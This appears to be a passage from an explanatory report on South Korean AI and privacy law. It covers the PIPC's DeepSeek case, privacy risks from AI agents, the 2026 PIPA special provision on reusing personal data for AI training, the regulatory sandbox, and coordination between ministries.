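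The transfers included users' prompts, which DeepSeek sent to Volcano, a cloud company affiliated with TikTok's owner, ByteDance. DeepSeek said it used Volcano's services to improve security and the user experience. The PIPC replied that this did not require sending whole prompts, and DeepSeek stopped sending them on 10 April.

Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025) lists further failings:

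- Users could not opt out of having their inputs used for training, and the company had not explained this use properly.
- The privacy policy existed only in Chinese and English. It left out how the company destroyed data, how it kept data safe and how to contact its data protection officer.
- DeepSeek had no safeguards for the data of children under 14.

The policy also stated that DeepSeek collected users' keyboard patterns and rhythms. The company said it had never done so and had written the clause while still designing the service. The policy was therefore inaccurate because it overstated what the company collected.

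Nam Seok, who led the investigation, said that ChatGPT and other services also transfer data abroad. Unlike them, DeepSeek had done so without informing its users or obtaining their permission.

The PIPC issued DeepSeek a corrective recommendation, although newspapers wrote that it had "ordered" changes. Under the recommendation, DeepSeek had to secure a legal basis for transfers abroad, delete the prompts it had already sent to Volcano and publish a privacy policy in Korean. The PIPC separately advised it to delete children's data, strengthen security and appoint a domestic representative. The recommendation would have the force of a corrective order if DeepSeek accepted it within ten days, and the company would then have to report its progress within 60 days.

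Downloads resumed on 28 April. By then DeepSeek had added a Korean section to its policy, named the four foreign recipients and let users refuse the transfers, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. It had introduced the training opt-out in March. A PIPC official said the commission had not yet verified that the prompts held by Volcano had been deleted. The PIPC planned at least two follow-up reviews. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* lists the case as concluded on 27 November 2025. None of these accounts mentions a fine or confirms that the prompts were deleted.

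On 30 January 2025, Italy's data protection authority banned DeepSeek from processing Italian users' data, after the company claimed that EU law did not apply to it. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) notes that the ban was still in force a year later. It attributes DeepSeek's quicker cooperation in South Korea partly to the PIPC's record of tough enforcement, along with market incentives and accountability structures. The PIPC had also asked for less at the start, since existing users kept their access. One company's conduct in two countries is too little evidence to show how much each of these causes mattered.

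### What the AI Basic Act would have added

DeepSeek suspended downloads almost a year before the AI Basic Act took effect. Had the Act been in force, Article 31 would have covered few if any of the failings the PIPC found, because it does not regulate transfers abroad, training on users' inputs or the collection of children's data. MSIT could have checked whether DeepSeek told users they were dealing with AI and labelled its output, but neither point appears in the published findings.

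The language of the documents is a possible exception. If DeepSeek had given its advance notice only in terms of use written in Chinese and English, MSIT could have argued that the company had not really notified Korean users. Even then, the ministry could have demanded only a clearer notice about AI, not a complete privacy policy.

The Act's other duties would probably not have filled the gap. Its safety rules for very large models start at 10²⁶ operations of training compute, according to the law firm Cooley. DeepSeek put the cost of training its model at $5.6 million, which suggests it used far less compute than that. Wide use alone also does not make a general chatbot high-impact AI, so MSIT's guidance on lawful data collection for high-impact systems would not normally apply.

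Both laws can require a foreign company to appoint a domestic representative. Under the AI Basic Act, the user threshold is an average of one million daily users in South Korea over the last three months of the previous year. DeepSeek, which had not launched there by the end of 2024, had about 50,000 daily users. The Act would have required it to appoint a representative only if it met one of the revenue thresholds, such as more than 10 billion won from AI services in the previous year.

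### AI agents and the public-private council

If the furniture shop then lets its chatbot change delivery addresses, issue refunds and book couriers, the chatbot becomes an AI agent, which carries out tasks by connecting to other services. In March 2026, the PIPC warned that an agent's authority could grow unintentionally as it connects to more services, according to MLex's *South Korean regulator explores privacy risks from emerging agentic AI systems* (2026).

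The PIPC is developing its approach with a public-private council on AI privacy formed in October 2023. The council began a second term in response to AI agents and similar technology. According to Bang Eun-ju's *AI에이전트 시대, 프라이버시보호는?* (ZDNet Korea, 2026), its 36 members come from universities, industry, the legal profession and civic groups, and PIPC chair Song Kyung-hee leads it jointly with Kwon Chang-hwan, a judge. Three subcommittees work on data processing standards, risk management and the rights of data subjects.

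At the council's meeting on 23 September 2026, Kim Byoung-pil, a professor at the technical university KAIST, presented interviews with 15 organisations that develop or use AI. The organisations saw the main dangers as excessive permissions and prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions that make the AI misbehave. *AI가 '알아서' 일하는 에이전틱 AI 시대* (2026), by Choi Hyo-kyung of iNews24, gives the number of organisations that found each legal question unclear. Each organisation could name more than one question.

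| Unclear question | Organisations, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| The legal status of each company involved, and who is responsible | 8 |
| How much of a user's authority an agent can receive | 7 |
| For what purposes a company may use information the AI creates or combines | 6 |
| How long to keep conversation records and long-term memory | 6 |

Fifteen interviews can identify problems without showing how common they are. Still, the first question is a difficult one for the shop. If its agent passes a customer's address to the wrong courier, the shop, the model developer or the provider of the booking tool could be at fault. The shop's status as a deployer under the AI Basic Act does not determine which of them is the data controller under PIPA.

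In the meantime, the organisations generally require a person to approve payments, changes to personal data, transfers to outsiders and changes to an agent's permissions. Some use a separate control system, rather than the model, to decide on access to personal data. Kim wants the PIPC's guide to specify which tasks an agent may complete without approval, how long companies may keep the agent's records, and how developers, service providers and toolmakers share responsibility.

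On 7 December 2026, Song told reporters that the PIPC would publish that guide before the end of the month. An Se-jun of iNews24 reports her comments in *송경희 개보위원장 "AI 에이전트, 최소한의 개인정보에만 접근해야"* (2026). She said an agent should access only the minimum information it needs to carry out an instruction, because going further could amount to collecting data beyond the user's consent. She also asked whether companies whose agents connect to outside tools have taken the safety measures expected of a data controller. The guide will clarify as far as possible what PIPA already covers, but Song expects agents to need some additional rules.

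## Personal data for AI training, and how the ministries coordinate

A delivery company whose robots film the street so they can steer might later want to use the video, which shows thousands of passers-by, to train a model that predicts how pedestrians move. Article 15 of the AI Basic Act directs the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) to promote the supply of training data, and MSIT listed support for such data among the Act's main points when it passed (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2024). But PIPA restricts the reuse of personal data beyond the purpose for which a company collected it.

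Article 15 does not remove that restriction, because a ministry's duty to promote data does not give a company permission to use it. Even if the company collected the video lawfully, it needs separate consent or another legal basis to use it for the new purpose. It could also pseudonymise or anonymise the video, but that may remove what the model has to learn. In *"AI용 데이터 쉽게 활용"* (2026), Bang Eun-ju of ZDNet Korea explains that self-driving AI must learn people's posture, the layout of a scene and the small movements of drivers and pedestrians. Blurring faces, for example, would hide which way a pedestrian is looking.

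### The regulatory sandbox

Until now, some companies have avoided the problem through the regulatory sandbox, which suspends particular rules so that a company can test a new product. An exemption normally lasts two years, and four at most.

In *AI, 안전 검증하면서 혁신으로 나아가야* (2026), Kwon Eun-gu, a patent attorney at Hwawoo, describes three exemptions from that year. On 6 May, MSIT let a project film in a hospital trauma room, where many patients are unconscious, as long as it sought consent afterwards and de-identified the footage. The same day, delivery robot developers gained permission to use unedited video. On 30 July, a service that checks phone calls for the voices of known scammers received an exemption.

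According to Kwon, the AI Basic Act directs the state to actively support sandbox exemptions under a separate law on ICT convergence when publicly funded research leads to AI products. An exemption covers only the rules it lists, so the company must still meet its other duties, including those under the AI Basic Act. The company must also tell users about the exemption and pay for any damage it causes. Kwon points out that the patients, pedestrians and callers in these cases never applied to join a sandbox.

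The time limit suits a trial better than a finished product. A robot company will probably want to retrain its model for as long as it runs robots, but its exemption lasts four years at most.

When the AI special provision passed, the PIPC raised a different objection, that exemptions in industry-promotion laws had not protected privacy well enough. It argued that the legal basis therefore belonged in the general privacy law, under the authority that supervises personal data. The PIPC gave no example of a sandbox project that had harmed anyone, and its argument favours its own authority. The concern is still reasonable, because a ministry responsible for promoting an industry has less incentive to refuse a promising project.

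### What the AI special provision allows

The National Assembly passed the special provision on 20 August 2026, combining bills that two lawmakers had introduced in early 2025. It adds Articles 28-12 to 28-15 to PIPA. Data controllers will be able to reuse lawfully collected personal data, in its original form and without new consent, to develop AI or improve its performance. The PIPC must approve each use. BKL's *National Assembly Passes PIPA Amendment* (2026), a client note by the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee, sets out three requirements:

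1. Pseudonymised or anonymised data would make the AI difficult to develop.
2. The controller has safeguards that meet the standards in PIPA's enforcement decree, such as a secure environment for processing the data.
3. The purpose includes serving the public interest, protecting data subjects or others, or promoting a social benefit. The risk of unjustifiably harming anyone's interests must also be clearly low.

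The PIPC's English press release joins the first requirement and the public-interest requirement with "or", which suggests that meeting either is enough. The Korean release requires both, according to Bang, as does the English summary in MLex's *South Korea creates new legal pathway for personal-data use in AI development* (2026). BKL's article-by-article account of the amendment confirms that a controller must meet all three requirements. Shin & Kim found the same rule in the version that the Assembly's Political Affairs Committee approved in May. The English release is marked as an unofficial translation, so its "or" is not a reliable guide to the rule.

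Under the actual test, the robot company must show both that blurring ruined the video and that its training has a public or social benefit. Under the "or" version, it could train any commercial model after showing only the first. Fewer collisions with pedestrians would plausibly count as a benefit, but faster deliveries alone probably would not. BKL advises companies not to base their case on technical improvement or efficiency, and suggests benefits such as safer services, lower social costs and better accessibility.

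The provision covers only the reuse of data that a controller already holds. BKL warns that companies need a separate legal analysis if they want to collect new data, give data to others or work in a regulated sector such as finance. So the robot company could not rely on the provision alone to buy another company's street video. Training on publicly available data is also a separate matter.

### How approval works

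A company applies to the PIPC, which carries out an on-site check. An expert committee reviews the application first, and then the PIPC reviews it. According to Bang, a decision should take no more than 30 days for a new kind of project and 15 days if the PIPC has already reviewed a similar one. The PIPC can attach conditions to its approval.

For riskier projects, such as those that use sensitive data, the company must first submit a "risk factor assessment". BKL expects this to cover discrimination and bias as well as privacy. If so, it would overlap with the AI Basic Act's assessment of effects on fundamental rights, and a company developing high-impact AI might have to consider three assessments instead of two. BKL suggests fitting the risk factor assessment into existing internal reviews.

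Approval exempts the company only from the PIPA provisions that the PIPC selects, case by case, from a list in Article 28-15. The list includes the limits on reuse, the duty to tell people where their data came from, and the rules on sensitive data, cameras and outsourcing abroad. The Assembly's Legislation and Judiciary Committee added wording to make clear that none of these exemptions is automatic.

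Shin & Kim's version of the list does not include people's rights to see their data or have its processing suspended. But people can use those rights only if they know about the project, and few of those filmed by a passing robot are likely to read the required disclosures. The company must describe the reuse in its privacy policy, and the PIPC must publish the applicant's name, the main points of its review and a summary of any risk assessment.

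After approval, the PIPC must check periodically that the company is complying. It must stop the processing entirely in any of these cases:

- The company obtained approval by deception.
- The company no longer meets the requirements or the PIPC's conditions.
- The company has not started within six months and has no good reason for the delay.
- The purpose has clearly become impossible to achieve.

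The company must then take "necessary measures" and report the results. BKL's note does not define these measures. They could mean deleting the video, but it is less clear what the company would have to do about a model already trained on it.

The table compares the special provision with the sandbox.

| | Regulatory sandbox | AI special provision |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Industry-promotion laws | PIPA |
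| Main purpose | Testing a product under a temporary exemption | Reusing personal data to develop or improve AI |
| Duration | Two years, with a maximum of four | No equivalent fixed limit, but the PIPC can stop the processing |
| Who approves | MSIT, in the trauma-room case | The PIPC |
| Protection of personal data | Conditions attached to each exemption | Statutory requirements, plus any conditions that the PIPC adds |

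### Who supervises the PIPC

Shin & Kim describe the system as effectively a permit requirement. Kyoungsic Min of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, objects to that structure in *Trusting the regulator, not the rules*, an analysis written before the final vote. Min argues that the amendment moves the decision to the regulator, when privacy law could instead set enforceable limits and hold companies accountable for staying within them. Min therefore asks who would supervise the regulator.

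The PIPC must publish its approvals, which partly addresses this concern because outsiders can see which companies applied and compare the decisions. Some details may be missing, since BKL advises applicants to consider which trade secrets and security details to withhold. "Social benefit" and "clearly low" risk are also broad terms that will mean little until the PIPC has decided some cases.

The PIPC promotes the provision but must also refuse applications that carry too much risk, which adds to Min's concern. Its chair, Song Kyung-hee, presented the provision as a reasonable way to widen the use of personal data at a time when AI determines national competitiveness. A published refusal with reasons would be better evidence of the commission's independence than a list of approvals.

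### The draft decree

The provision takes effect on 9 March 2027. The PIPC published a draft decree with the detailed rules on 23 November 2026 and is accepting comments until 4 January 2027, as Lee Kyung-tae of Newspim reports in *개인정보위, AI 개발 특례 시행령 입법예고* (2026). That leaves about nine weeks after the comment period to finish the decree.

Under the draft, a company would have to name a person responsible for the data and destroy the data once it no longer needs it, according to *AI 개발에 개인정보 이용 시 책임자 지정* (2026) by Park Jin-young of the newspaper Segye Ilbo. Park's follow-up, *AI 개발에 개인정보 활용 길 열려* (2026), adds that high-risk projects would need a prior risk assessment and strict access controls. So the robot company would have to decide whether it still needs the original video after training its first model. If it plans to retrain, it should probably explain this in its application.

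In *AI 개인정보 특례 내년 3월 시행* (2026), Jang Yu-mi of ZDNet Korea writes that besides preparing the application, companies should put their access rights, logs, storage and deletion procedures in order before March.

### The committee and the council of AI officers

The special provision gives the PIPC some influence over industrial policy, which other parts of the government coordinate. The National AI Strategy Committee, a presidential body under Article 7 of the AI Basic Act, leads this coordination. In February 2026, the committee and MSIT issued *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), an AI action plan for 2026 to 2028. It also serves as the master plan that Shin & Kim say MSIT must draw up every three years with other ministries. Regulatory reform is one of the plan's twelve areas.

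Ministries also meet in a council of chief AI officers, chaired by the president's senior secretary for AI. On 2 October 2026, the council grew from 28 mainly ministerial-level bodies to 42 by adding 14 vice-ministerial ones, such as the Ministry of Government Legislation. Park Jong-jin of the Electronic Times covers the meeting in *이해민 AI수석 "부처 간 칸막이 없애야"* (2026). The new chair, Lee Hae-min, complained that barriers between ministries slow down even good policies. The agenda included a PIPC item on managing personal data in the public sector and the committee's proposed framework for AI legislation, so the PIPC had an opportunity to discuss the framework.

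The committee adopted that framework on 6 November. Its full-time vice-chair, Ha Jung-woo, said that ministries would follow a common direction, centred on the AI Basic Act, when they write or amend their own laws. In *하정우 부위원장 "AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화"* (2026), Jo Byeo-ri of the Electronic Times reports his reasons: members of the current Assembly have introduced 477 AI-related bills, at more than four times the previous Assembly's monthly rate, and Ha wants companies to be able to predict the rules and the public to feel safe.

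### What this means for an independent regulator

Ha was talking about how the government writes laws, so his statement does not move any investigation, fine or approval from the PIPC to the committee. The committee could have more influence when the government prepares amendments to PIPA. If the PIPC has a seat on the committee, it is one participant among many, since about 60 people attended the November meeting.

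The effect on the PIPC depends on what "centred on the AI Basic Act" means. It could mean consistent definitions and clear cross-references between laws. The PIPC would lose little from this, and might gain the link to PIPA that Article 5 does not spell out and the formal cooperation that scholars have called for. The phrase could also mean that changes to PIPA must serve the AI Basic Act's goal of national competitiveness. The PIPC would then still be free to enforce PIPA, but PIPA might protect people less.

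The Korea Legislation Research Institute's table of contents places Article 15, on training data, in the AI Basic Act's chapter on developing AI technology and "fostering of the industry". When the PIPC objected to exemptions in industry-promotion laws, it did not name the AI Basic Act, but its reasoning would apply if a future bill added a personal data exemption to that chapter. A ministry could use the framework to argue that such an exemption belongs in the AI Basic Act. The two approaches have not yet conflicted over a bill, because the Assembly had already put the special provision in PIPA by the time the committee adopted the framework.

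### The PIPC's plans for other ministries

The PIPC also coordinates ministries through a privacy plan that it draws up every three years with the heads of central government agencies. It presented the plan for 2027 to 2029 to a meeting of economic ministers on 3 July 2026. Under this plan, which Bang describes in *개보위 "AI 유연 적용 규율로 전환"* (2026), the PIPC and the responsible ministry would jointly inspect higher-risk fields such as telecommunications, education and employment. An employer with an AI hiring tool could therefore face a joint privacy inspection, while MSIT would remain responsible for overseeing the tool under the AI Basic Act.

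In the plan, the PIPC also promises to reduce duplicate privacy rules, and it intends to work closely with the bodies responsible for AI and data policy to clarify how digital laws apply alongside one another. MSIT is the obvious partner. The promise to clarify suggests that the PIPC also sees the relationship between these laws as unclear, although Bang's account does not mention the AI Basic Act by name.

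The plan could also create new overlap, because the PIPC wants to prevent data manipulation through deepfakes and establish formal rules on AI transparency, and both goals relate to Article 31 of the AI Basic Act. PIPC rules that cover only how AI uses personal data would complement MSIT's, but if they also cover how companies label AI output, chatbot providers could have two sets of labelling rules.

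The PIPC's guidelines for AI in the public sector affect other ministries more immediately. It released them on 23 July 2026 at a ministerial meeting on science and technology, as PIPC (2026) explains in its announcement. The guidelines divide public-sector AI into three types:

| Type of use | Main advice |
|---|---|
| Simple assistance, such as summaries and chatbots | Tell staff which uses are allowed, and filter inputs and outputs |
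| Combining and analysing data, or making recommendations | Check the legal basis for linking databases, and limit access and excessive inferences |
| Selecting people or making decisions, such as choosing who receives benefits | Check that AI is necessary and lawful, monitor accuracy and bias, and let people object or ask for an explanation or review |

The third type resembles high-impact AI, but the PIPC's classification does not decide whether a system falls into that category.

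The guidelines also ask each public institution to connect its privacy and AI departments, centred on the chief privacy officer and chief AI officer. This could solve some practical problems before they reach either regulator. For example, a chief AI officer who wants to train a model on welfare records would hear from the privacy officer before the project starts. A PIPC help desk offers legal interpretations and directs institutions to schemes such as prior adequacy reviews and the sandbox.

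### Joint work with MSIT and the next reform

In July 2026, the PIPC also told President Lee Jae-myung that it would seek MSIT's help to develop AI that analyses system logs after a data leak, according to Bang's *개보위, AI개발 리스크 해소 '안심 지원 체계' 구축* (2026). The project could help investigators respond faster, but it does not address which regulator should lead when an AI product may breach both laws.

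The PIPC is also considering wider changes to its own rules, and in August 2026 it opened a public consultation on reforming the privacy framework for the AI era. Song told the National Assembly on 13 October that the PIPC would review and improve the current system to suit AI, as Bang reports in *송경희 개보위원장 "개인정보 제도, AI시대 부합 검토 및 개선"* (2026). If the review leads to another PIPA amendment, the PIPC will have to prepare it under the legislative framework the committee adopted in November.
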